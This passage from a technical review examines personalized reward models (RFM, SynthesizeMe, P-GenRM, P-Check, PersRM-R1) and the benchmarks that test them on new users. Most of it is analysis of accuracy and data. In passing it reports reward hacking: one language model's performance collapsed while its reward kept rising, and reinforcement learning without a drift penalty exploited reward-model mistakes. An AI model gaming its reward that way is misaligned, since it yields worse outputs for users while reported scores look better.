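The wording of the prompt may partly explain why the models failed. It instructed them to act as impartial judges of quality and to be as objective as possible. It presented the past choices as help in understanding the task, without mentioning that they came from one person whose tastes the model should predict. Much stronger language models have also appeared since. The result therefore shows only that these two models failed with this prompt, not that language models can't learn a person's tastes from examples.

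### Leaving out a whole reward model

Barreto and colleagues had chosen the properties that determined the simulated users' preferences. For a less artificial test, they used existing reward models as the users, eight on UltraFeedback and the ten that come with PersonalLLM. They left out each reward model in turn, trained RFM on the choices of the others, gave it 50 comparisons from the one left out, and tested it on that model's other choices.

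This setup comes closer to testing a new kind of user than a random split does. No training user followed the reward model being tested, so RFM could not succeed by matching the new user to a group it had seen in training.

RFM matched or significantly beat both the baseline and the version with a personal last layer in most cases. It did so with only seven or nine training raters, far fewer than the bound would recommend. But two features of the test make this less impressive:

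- **The reward models are related.** Six of the eight used on UltraFeedback come in pairs from the same three developers. When one of a pair is the test user, its sibling stays in the training set. All of the models also learned from human preference data, and Barreto and colleagues note that they tend to agree with one another.
- **The pairs are unusually divisive.** To counter that agreement, the researchers dropped every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. On the remaining pairs, a single ranking can agree with at most five of the eight models, or seven of the ten. This filter holds down the non-personalized baseline, much as Poddar and colleagues' filter did.

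Barreto and colleagues expect that RFM's lead would be larger with the real people behind these reward models, because each reward model has already averaged away much of their disagreement. This is plausible, but real people are less consistent than reward models and rarely supply 50 comparisons. Similar linear models also gained little or nothing in the repeated comparisons on PRISM and TL;DR, which is a reason for caution.

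### Which raters: the user-diversity condition

Adding raters doesn't help if they all lack the same interest. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) finds that a linear personalized model needs users diverse enough that their weights span the feature directions that can change the best response.

Suppose there are two features, detail and humor, and every user gives each a weight of 0.5. A model scores one response a point too high on detail and a point too low on humor. The two errors cancel in every user's reward, so these users' choices cannot reveal them. If instead one user weights detail at 0.8 and humor at 0.2, and another does the reverse, the same errors raise the response's reward by 0.6 for the first user and lower it by 0.6 for the second. Their choices will sometimes differ from the model's predictions, and training can then correct the errors.

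Kang measures this by the squared change in reward, averaged over the users, which is 0 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The formal condition requires this average to stay above some positive minimum for all errors that would noticeably worsen some user's recommended response, with the users' weights almost correct. One way to guarantee this is for the weights to have full rank, which means that every direction in feature space matters to at least one user. Full rank requires at least as many users as features.

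The main result concerns a system that learns while serving a fixed group of users. In each round, one user sends a prompt, the system samples responses that it currently scores highly for that user, the user picks one, and the system refits its features and every user's weights. Regret is the reward lost when the system's top-scored response is not the user's real favourite. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even without deliberate experimentation. Otherwise, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class.

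The failing case never arises under the paper's assumptions, because two results in Kang's appendix together imply that the diversity condition always holds. The first is that, under those assumptions, any model that recommends noticeably worse responses must also predict the users' choices measurably worse. The second is that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition.

Errors that can't be detected from the choices of a fixed group don't harm that group. In the two-feature example, when everyone has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the errors don't change anyone's reward, so they don't change anyone's best response and cause no regret.

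Kang's simulation covers only the favourable case. It has ten users, ten features, and 100 prompts and 100 possible responses for each user. Nearly all the regret came early in the 400,000 rounds. In one run, the last mistake came at round 102,781. In another, total regret rose by less than 1% in the second half, although occasional mistakes continued until as late as round 379,720. Each of the three sampling settings had only one run. In a separate simulation with stored choices from 10, 50 or 100 users, average regret fell roughly exponentially as the data grew.

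The theory assumes a finite set of users, rewards that are linear in the shared features, and a clear margin between each user's best response and the next best. The theorems and simulations keep the same users throughout, so neither covers a user who arrives after training.

### From known users to a new one

Extending the condition to unseen users is an inference, but they are the users whom a lack of diversity among training raters would harm. Suppose a model has learned the faulty features from users who all weighted detail and humor equally. For a new user who cares only about detail, the errors no longer cancel, and the response's reward is one point too high. Adaptation can't reliably fix this because the features stay frozen. To serve any new user, the training raters' weights would have to span every direction that matters to that user, even those that don't affect the raters' own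 recommendations.

This helps to explain the results for RFM. Every simulated rater had an opinion on all 13 properties, so even 20 random raters would almost certainly have spanned them. Accuracy still rose with more raters and labels, which suggests that spanning is a minimum requirement and that learning the features well takes more data. In the tests with reward models as raters, seven raters could identify at most seven independent directions. RFM could therefore predict the eighth rater's preferences only as far as they resembled a weighted mixture of the other seven.

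It also affects whom a developer should recruit. Kang points out that raters should differ in how they weigh qualities, and that demographic variety in general is not what counts. Raters who weigh the same qualities in the same proportions would add little even if they came from many countries, but a few people with unusual tastes could add a new direction of preference.

Random recruitment finds such people only if the group is large. Suppose one person in 100 cares about a quality that nobody else does. A random group of 20 raters would include no such person 82% of the time. A group of 400 would include none about 2% of the time, and four on average. If each of them labelled ten pairs, the model would have about 40 comparisons to learn the quality from, and fewer if some pairs lacked it.

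## PersonalRewardBench: written profiles for real users absent from training

A written profile such as "enjoys dry humor, dislikes bullet points" can describe tastes that a fixed set of reward features misses. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to measure how well reward models use such profiles for real users.

### The people and the pairs

The benchmark covers 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM participants (the paper gives both 720 and 723). Ryan and colleagues assigned roughly 40% of the users to training, 10% to tuning and 50% to testing, which put 89 Arena users and 378 PRISM participants in the test group.

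Test users still supply adaptation examples. Each user's pairs are split chronologically, with the first half used to build the profile, the next 20% to check it, and the last 30% for the test. The median Arena user has 7 pairs and the median PRISM participant has 22, which leaves about 5 and 15 pairs to learn from.

Three filters removed most of the original data:

| Pairs left after each filter | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
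|---|---|---|
| No filter | 33,000 | 68,371 |
| User has at least five pairs | 10,092 | 52,580 |
| Reasonable people might disagree about the answer | 3,927 | 26,663 |
| Five language models do not all agree | 1,338 | 16,705 |

GPT-4o-mini applied the second filter after tuning brought its agreement with the researchers' own labels to 83%. For the third, five language models judged every pair, and the researchers dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. They considered such pairs either too obvious or the result of a careless or mischievous choice.

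The last filter keeps only pairs on which the five models disagree, which pushes ready-made judges toward chance. Suppose all five models pick the user's preferred response on 45 of 100 pairs, all pick the other response on 20, and split on the remaining 35, where each model is right half the time. Each model is then right on 62.5% of the pairs before the filter and 50% after it. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 8B scores 53.7% on Arena and 52.8% on PRISM without user information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model that was not used in the filtering, scores 68.1% on Arena without user information, but only 56.5% on PRISM.

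The filters in PersonalRewardBench, unlike those in Poddar's and Barreto's simulations, do not limit how well a single ranking can do. People wrote their own prompts, so each pair normally records one person's choice, and a model that ignores users could in principle get every pair right. Disagreement among language models may mean that tastes differ or that the pair is hard to judge.

### SynthesizeMe: from choices to a persona

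SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, turns a user's past choices into a prompt:

1. A language model reads one of the user's past prompts with both responses, guesses which response the user chose, and gives a reason. The method keeps the reason only if the guess is right.
2. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices. Each set of reasons then serves as context while the model predicts the choices reserved for checking, and the most accurate set wins.
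3. The model writes a persona from the winning reasons.
4. With the persona in the prompt, ten more rounds select the past choices that work best as examples.

The checks in steps 2 and 4 are weak for most users. A PRISM participant with 22 pairs has about four choices reserved for checking, and an Arena user with seven pairs has only one or two. With four choices, if the reasons were worthless and each of the ten rounds were independent guessing, there would be a 48% chance that at least one round got all four right.

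Ryan and colleagues gave the results to Llama models acting as judges, which were prompted to choose the response the user would prefer. The persona rows for the 8-billion-parameter model use writing instructions tuned with the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Information about the user | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.70% | 56.69% | 52.80% | 54.35% |
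| Persona | 59.15% | 53.70% | 54.95% | 53.84% |
| Selected examples | 55.11% | 61.97% | 54.93% | 57.76% |
| Persona and examples | 61.62% | 61.97% | 55.24% | 56.99% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 points on Arena and ±1.25 on PRISM. Personas helped the 8-billion-parameter model, especially on Arena. The larger model's whole gain came from the examples, and adding a persona alone slightly lowered its score. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about half a point at best on either dataset.

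The personas may be too general to help much. PRISM participants each wrote a sentence or two about what they want from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona strongly matched a statement. It found a strong match for 56.1% of the 70-billion-parameter model's personas when they were paired with the right person's statement, but also for 46% to 47% when they were paired with someone else's.

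Longer histories helped on Arena, where each extra choice added about 0.8 points as histories grew from 2 to 15 choices. PRISM showed no comparable trend. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because PRISM participants had only five or six conversations each, so extra choices often concern the same subject.

Personas and examples are plain text, so one model can write them for another to use. Accuracy depended mainly on the strength of the model using them. GPT-4o-mini did best, and it improved even with prompts written by the smallest Llama. The persona-writing instructions also carried over to Arena, although Ryan and colleagues tuned them only on PRISM users.

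Accuracy rose in 12 of 14 comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.2 points, when each of seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families ran every step of the method. Both exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Arena. Ryan and colleagues think these models may have been trained on Arena's data, which is public.

### A better score without any profile

The highest accuracy in the original PRISM tests came from a model that knew nothing about individual users. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models as ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and compared them with VPL, PAL and group preference optimization (GPO), a small network that reads a user's past choices and predicts the next one. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the results were:

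| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | 56.69% | 56.48% |
| VPL | 54.93% | 58.23% |
| PAL | 56.69% | 54.23% |
| Fine-tuned, non-personalized | 68.31% | 64.29% |
| Fine-tuned, with personas and examples | 69.72% | 62.74% |

The non-personalized model scored 61.66% on PRISM with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 63.50% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The paper that introduced P-GenRM later replicated this test and reported about 63% at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

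This baseline had two advantages over the personalized models. It trained on everything except the test users' final 30% of pairs, so it had already learned from their earlier choices, although it could not tell users apart. It also used the unfiltered data, which has 43,532 training pairs from PRISM, while the filtered benchmark has only about 6,500 pairs from the 280 PRISM training users.

Much of its 6-point lead over VPL on PRISM therefore probably comes from the data. VPL and a non-personalized baseline scored within 1.4 points of each other on new users when Cai's and Lee's groups gave both the same PRISM data. Even so, the result supports Ryan and colleagues' advice that a developer with plenty of ordinary preference data should fine-tune on it before adding personalization. Adding personas and examples to the fine-tuned model made no difference larger than the margin of error.

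### What demographic facts add

SynthesizeMe can't write a persona until the user has made some choices. Demographic facts are available earlier, so they allow a zero-shot test. Ryan and colleagues gave the Llama judges the demographic details that PRISM had collected:

| Llama judge on PRISM | No user information | Demographic profile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.65% | 54.95% |
| 8 billion parameters | 52.80% | 54.06% |
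| 70 billion parameters | 54.35% | 53.89% |

Only the smallest model gained more than the margin of error, and for that model demographics worked better than SynthesizeMe. The largest model gained nothing, though it presumably contains the most information about how groups of people differ.

People's own statements about what they want may be more useful. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 model predicted participants' choices in a sample of PRISM when given different facts about them. With no such facts, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices. Demographics raised this to 63.3%, and a participant's description of how the AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. It reached 66.2% when o3 was given that description, an inferred persona and the participant's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality matter. These figures have no error bars, so the ranking of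 the smaller gains is uncertain.

### Demographics as a substitute for a name

A judge may ignore demographics because nobody has trained it to use them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Their data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

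For new texts rated by people seen in training, the demographic facts improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the facts to the number didn't help further. For people absent from training, each input gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. A new person's number cannot help, but their demographic facts could have, because a 42-year-old woman with a college degree, for example, shares those attributes with people in the training data.

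To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from raters who shared a common one. Among raters seen in training, the gains were largest for those with unique combinations, and there were no consistent gains for those with common ones. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can memorize how she rates without learning anything about women, Hispanic people or graduates.

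So a demographic reward model that does well on seen users may have learned to recognize individuals, and it could lose its advantage on new users. The evidence is limited because all the raters lived in the United States, the experiment covered only four attributes, and the raters judged texts rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers.

Other studies of subjective ratings found demographics more useful. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding either demographic facts or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding both improved them by 22%. Orlikowski and colleagues note that identifying numbers did worse than text alone in that study, the reverse of their own result, and suggest that the datasets or model designs may explain the conflict. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found demographics somewhat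 helpful for predicting toxicity ratings, but could predict the demographics themselves well from other information about the rater.

*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) learns a vector for each rater and reports little or no performance loss on unseen raters in four of five datasets. But according to Orlikowski and colleagues, the vectors did not beat a text-only model for the unseen raters.

Profiles based on behaviour carry more information than demographic ones. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compress examples of a rater's judgements into a written description of the rater's values. These descriptions kept over 70% of the examples' usable information and predicted ratings better than demographics in four of five datasets. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions. Using the descriptions and demographics together generally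 worked best.

### P-GenRM: a new rubric for every prompt

The qualities a person wants in a response can depend on the question, which a fixed persona doesn't take into account. P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Alibaba, reads the new prompt along with three of the user's past choices. It then writes a persona suited to that prompt, derives a rubric of weighted criteria, and scores each response against the rubric.

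When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, helpfulness was worth 30 of the rubric's 100 points and factual accuracy 20. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, factual accuracy was worth 25 points, and a new criterion, openness to several philosophical viewpoints, was worth 15.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it with 1 point for scoring the user's preferred response higher, plus up to half a point for an evaluation that covers the user's stated or inferred wishes, as rated by another language model. The last stage raises the share of difficult pairs and rewards only correct predictions. The ablations, which remove parts of the training, show what each stage contributed to the 8-billion-parameter version:

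| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 56.37% | 52.04% |
| After imitation | 66.76% | 57.08% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.07% | 63.82% |
| After training on harder pairs | 72.68% | 65.32% |
| Non-personalized baseline | 67.21% | 63.27% |

Reinforcement learning mattered most on PRISM. Both of its rewards helped, but removing the one for correct predictions hurt performance more. The finished model beat the baseline by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, about two standard errors in each case. The lead on PRISM is modest, but larger than most personalized methods have achieved there.

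P-GenRM also needs enough history. It scored 59.8% on Arena with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With fewer than three choices, ignoring the user would have worked better. Zhang and colleagues say that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern, but this doesn't really explain why the score rose 8 points with the third choice and didn't improve with the fourth.

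### Scores borrowed from similar users

To make better use of a short history, Zhang and colleagues sort users into 50 clusters by inferred preferences. Each cluster has a central point, or prototype, which further training adjusts to help predict its members' choices. A new user joins the nearest cluster. P-GenRM then scores the responses several times for that user and once for each of the most similar members, averages each set of scores, and adds the two averages.

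Suppose the user's own evaluations average 7.0 for response A and 6.6 for B, while those of similar users average 6.2 and 6.9. The totals are 13.2 for A and 13.5 for B, so B scores higher. The two averages count equally, so similar users' evaluations can overturn the user's own narrow preference.

| Own evaluations | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.68% | 65.32% |
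| 16 | 0 | 73.87% | 66.66% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.59% | 67.65% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.92% | 68.06% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.59% | 64.61% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.90% | 57.65% |

Adding scores from eight similar users to the user's own 16 evaluations improved results by 1.4 to 2 points. But increasing the user's own evaluations to 32 did almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from averaging out the model's inconsistency. Using sixteen similar users removed the gain, probably because the additional ones were less similar. On PRISM, similar users' scores alone did more than 5 points worse than the non-personalized baseline, so matching a new user to similar existing users may not be enough to serve them well.

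Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM outside its training data, on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the StackExchange websites with details of what each asker wanted to know. Six language models answered the questions, and three others graded the answers against those details to produce a reference ranking of the six. Each reward model then received three of a user's past interactions and scored the same answers. The researchers ranked the six models by these scores and calculated the rank correlation with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement. P-GenRM averaged 0.638 over three subject areas, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 0.581 for SynthesizeMe.

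These differences mean little because the test ranks only six models. P-GenRM's lead over Qwen3-235B equals the smallest possible change in one of the three rankings, such as two neighbouring models swapping positions. The test also combines all users' questions before ranking the models, so a reward model that doesn't account for individual tastes could still score perfectly by favouring the models that usually write the best answers.

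### P-Check: new users on a new dataset

A more demanding test changes both the dataset and the users but still checks individual choices. In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) trained only on PRISM users, then tested on unseen PRISM users, Arena users, and BESPOKE, a personalization benchmark they had helped create.

The system summarizes a user's past choices and passes the summary and the new prompt to a 3-billion-parameter model, which writes a checklist. Each item is labeled essential, important or optional. A language model judge scores each response from 1 to 10 on every item, and the weighted sum of these scores is the reward.

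Seo and Lee decide which training items get the top label by collecting responses written for people with very different tastes. An item counts as important if, once it is removed, those responses score as well as the one the user chose. Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.0% on PRISM and from 75.5% to 66.7% on BESPOKE.

| Method, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
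|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 52.80% | 53.56% | 55.46% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 55.24% | 58.83% | 54.67% |
| VPL | 58.23% | 53.36% | 53.54% |
| Fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe | 62.74% | 56.42% | 50.47% |
| P-Check | 65.11% | 61.56% | 75.48% |

The fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe was second best on PRISM but fell to chance on BESPOKE, below a judge given no information about the user. GPO and PAL were also close to chance on BESPOKE. The SynthesizeMe model's drop is larger than the drop from familiar to new users in most tests, which suggests that a change of prompts and tasks can hurt a fine-tuned reward model more than a change of people.

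P-Check held up much better, perhaps because it trains only the model that writes the criteria and leaves the scoring to an unmodified judge. The same 3-billion-parameter checklist writer also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to 64.8% on PRISM and from 60.1% to 69.4% on Arena.

The comparison omits a fine-tuned model without personalization. On PRISM, Ryan and colleagues' model of this kind scored less than a point below P-Check, although that model had the advantage of the test users' earlier choices. No one has published a score for such a model when it is moved from PRISM to Arena or BESPOKE, so it is unclear how much of P-Check's lead there comes from knowing the user and how much from having any sensible checklist for the prompt.

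An earlier experiment by Seo and Lee shows that judges have trouble identifying the criteria behind a user's choice. They gave four language models a user's history, a new prompt and two checklists, one that justified the user's actual choice and one that justified the opposite. The models identified the right checklist only 50% to 53% of the time. When given a correct checklist, the same models predicted more than 80% of choices.

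Applying criteria is therefore much easier for these models than inferring them from a few choices. But the correct checklists had an unfair advantage. They came from the user's choices between other responses to the same prompt, so they could include details of a good answer to that question as well as the user's general tastes.

### PersRM-R1: unfamiliar authors and genres

The input can also be a sample of the user's writing. PersRM-R1 (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is trained to reason in words before scoring how closely a response matches the style of one such sample. Its training data came from 63 authors of news articles, emails and essays. One test used five new authors. A harder one used blog posts, interviews and chat logs by three people, and neither the people nor these genres appeared in training.

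The 7-billion-parameter version scored 93.8% and 94.6% on the two groups of new authors and 92.3% on the new genres. Before training, the same Qwen model scored 72.4% on the new genres, so training on familiar genres helped with unfamiliar ones. But Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.7% on those genres with no special training, which suggests a large general-purpose model can already do this task.

These figures are much higher than those on PRISM because the task is different. In each pair, the "preferred" response is another text by the same author or a lightly reworded copy of one. The alternative is someone else's text, an off-topic response, or a language model's imitation. PersRM-R1 therefore learned to recognize an author's style. Nobody asked the authors which text they liked better, and a person who writes long, rambling emails may still want short answers from a chatbot.

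## Personalized RewardBench and Pref-LaMP: does better scoring give better responses?

Developers use reward models to get better responses, but a model can have high pairwise accuracy on existing responses without helping much with that. Suppose a language model writes ten responses to a prompt, which makes 45 pairs. One reward model orders them perfectly, except that it puts the worst response first. It gets 36 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%, but a system that keeps only the top-scoring response (best-of-n, here with n = 10) will show the user the worst one. A second reward model puts the best response first and orders the other nine at random. Its accuracy is only about 60%, but with best-of-10 the user sees the best response.

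Ordinary reward models have this problem too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak link, in a synthetic setting, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained on its scores. In an experiment in *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, but training with one of them made a language model's performance collapse even as its reward kept rising.

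### Two good answers, one that fits the asker

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a benchmark that isolates personal fit and also predicts response quality. They took 2,830 StackExchange questions from LaMP-QA, each by a different user. Each question has about five rubric aspects, or points the asker wanted covered, which are drawn from what the asker wrote. (The similarly named PersonalRewardBench is a different benchmark that contains real people's choices.)

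Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, using the question and ten of the asker's past posts. The prompt listed the rubric aspects as things the user expects to see when it wrote the chosen response, and as things to avoid when it wrote the rejected one. In one pair, the asker was bored with a PhD and wondered whether to tell the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and a change of method. The rejected one also draws on the asker's history but discusses only how to make the research more interesting.

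Five annotators then divided up the pairs and scored each response from 1 to 5. Responses they criticized went back for rewriting, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. Chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the asker's rubric, while rejected ones averaged about 1.5. Scores for general quality were much closer, though not equal. For example, helpfulness averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for chosen responses and 4.3 to 4.6 for rejected ones.

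The two responses differ somewhat in helpfulness, and a model that knows nothing about the user can still gain from that difference, so Ma and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the responses differ only in personal fit. The annotators worked from the written rubrics, and the people who asked the questions never compared the two responses.

### Scores with and without the user

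Most of the models in the main test received no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. When it was also given the rubric, it scored 98% to 99%, so the right choice is clear once a model is told what the asker wants.

Larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored 67.1% on society, against 75.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Skywork's 1-billion-parameter model beat its 8-billion-parameter one by almost 4 points on lifestyle.

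A model without any user information can reach 76%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between personal needs and ordinary good advice. Talking to one's supervisor, for example, is sensible for most bored PhD students. Style may also play a part. A simple classifier given only how often each response used 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", scored 61% to 65% after training on part of the benchmark. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but the classifier did about as well as several of the reward models. Their better evidence is that paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

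They also fine-tuned personalized reward models on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a persona that a language model had written from each user's earlier questions. These are averages over the three subject areas:

| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
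| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Personas raised 12 of the 15 subject-area scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, but only 5 of 15 for the smaller models. A Bradley–Terry model without a persona had the highest average, although the paper's appendix suggests that this model may still have received some text from the user's profile.

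PAL's low scores come from a modified version of the system. The original can't tell new users apart until they supply comparisons, and the users here had supplied none. Ma and colleagues replaced its fitted user weights with a small network that predicts those weights from the user's five most recent posts. This makes PAL usable zero-shot, but the network has to learn how posts relate to preferences, which the original didn't have to do. They also changed VPL to take a description of the user as input instead of a set of past choices.

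### Six reward models put to work

Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better responses by using six ordinary reward models with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses in one test and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning in the other. A larger Qwen model then graded the responses against each asker's rubric. This grader had agreed with the annotators about which response was better on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs.

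| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rubric score, best-of-16 | Rubric score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The language model scored 0.136 without any reward model, and reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models lowered its score. Ma and colleagues had turned off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which makes it easier for training to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

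The least accurate of the six reward models, InternLM2 1.8B, came second in both the best-of-16 and reinforcement learning tests. The rank correlation between accuracy and rubric score was 0.26 in the first test and 0.37 in the second. With only six models, a random ranking would produce a correlation at least that high about a third of the time in the first test and a quarter of the time in the second. These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' description of accuracy on their benchmark as "a faithful predictor".

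The case for Personalized RewardBench rests more on measures that give extra weight to the top of the ranking. On one of these it scored 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the two halves of PersonalRewardBench. Most of that lead comes from correctly ranking InternLM2 7B first. The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the same rubrics defined its pairs and graded the final responses. None of the six reward models takes in information about the user, so the test can't show whether conditioning a reward model on the user leads to better responses.

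### Pref-LaMP: comparing responses with what people wrote

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, did test personalized reward models, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL. They argue that training a separate language model for every user costs too much, so they used reward-guided decoding, which steers one shared language model as it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and chooses the one with the highest value of

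log-probability of the token + λ × personalized reward

where λ sets how strongly the reward counts. They then checked whether this combined score, added up over a whole response, ranked the user's preferred response higher. They call the result policy accuracy.

Reward accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.08 to 0.31 on a version of TL;DR with two simulated tastes and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. On TL;DR, LoRe had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. A system with a small separate network for each user had a reward accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% of the language model with no reward.

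The study is also the third to repeat the PRISM comparison for new users. An ordinary reward model scored 64.5%, while the personalized systems ranged from 49% to 63%. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results because of a data preparation problem. That may be why two other groups couldn't match LoRe's 71%.

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses. To judge newly written ones, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their own papers. The author's title is the preferred response, and the title of a similar paper is the rejected one. The dataset has 485 researchers for training and 126 new ones, with about 49 comparisons each. The systems then wrote titles for the new researchers' papers, and these could be compared with the real titles.

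The simplest alternative needs no reward model. It puts eight of the researcher's earlier comparisons into the prompt, chosen either at random or by retrieving those most relevant to the new abstract. These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | – | 45.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
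| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

Retrieved examples beat LoRe, the best personalized reward model, by 2.9 points. Reward accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1 at all four language model sizes, from −0.11 to −0.15.

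### What three ROUGE-1 points mean

ROUGE-1 counts the individual words that two texts share. For example, an author's title, "Teaching robots to fold laundry", and a generated one, "Robots that learn to fold clothes", share three words, which is half of the generated title and 60% of the author's. The usual score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, here 54.5 out of 100. If each title had ten words with no repeats, each shared word would add 10 points, so a lead of 2.9 points would mean roughly one more matching word in every three or four titles.

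This is a crude measure of preference. It ignores word order, so "To fold laundry teaching robots" would score 100. "How machines can handle washing" would score 0, although the author might have accepted it too. Using retrieved examples also gave higher scores on ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, and on BERTScore, which compares meaning, so the result doesn't depend entirely on counting words. But nobody asked the researchers which generated title they preferred.

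The comparison also favored retrieved examples. The reward models had only half a billion parameters, even when the language model given the examples had 7 billion. When both had half a billion, LoRe scored 41.4 and retrieved examples scored 39.9. Retrieval also helps because a researcher's titles for similar papers are likely to contain words that belong in the new title.

Reward accuracy on Pref-LaMP is an imperfect measure too. A model can often reject the wrong title because that title describes a different paper, which requires no knowledge of the author. This probably explains why an ordinary reward model reached 85% accuracy. LoRe's ROUGE-1 was within 0.03 points of the ordinary model's at every language model size, which suggests that the two rewards changed the titles in much the same way, or hardly at all. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this way of using personalized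 rewards, but weaker evidence against personalized rewards in general.

The results show why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate its own results. The ordinary reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, while ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point.

### Where personalized scores did improve responses

The best evidence on the other side is that RFM beat its non-personalized baseline in best-of-n selection for simulated users absent from training. The test scored the chosen responses with the users' own formulas, so it avoids the circularity described above. Barreto and colleagues also point out that the candidate responses differed from those RFM had trained on.

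RFM's task was easier than that of the reward models in Pref-LaMP, because RFM scored complete responses. Reward-guided decoding needs sensible scores for half-written sentences, which most reward models aren't trained on. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this, though a model designed to score individual tokens did no better in their tests. RFM was also tested with simulated users, so its result doesn't show how much real users would gain.

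Zhang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with P-GenRM's scores outperformed models of about 70 billion parameters. This suggests that a personalized reward can be useful in training, but a result for one reward model can't show that a more accurate one would have led to better responses.

### A small ranker that needs no comparisons

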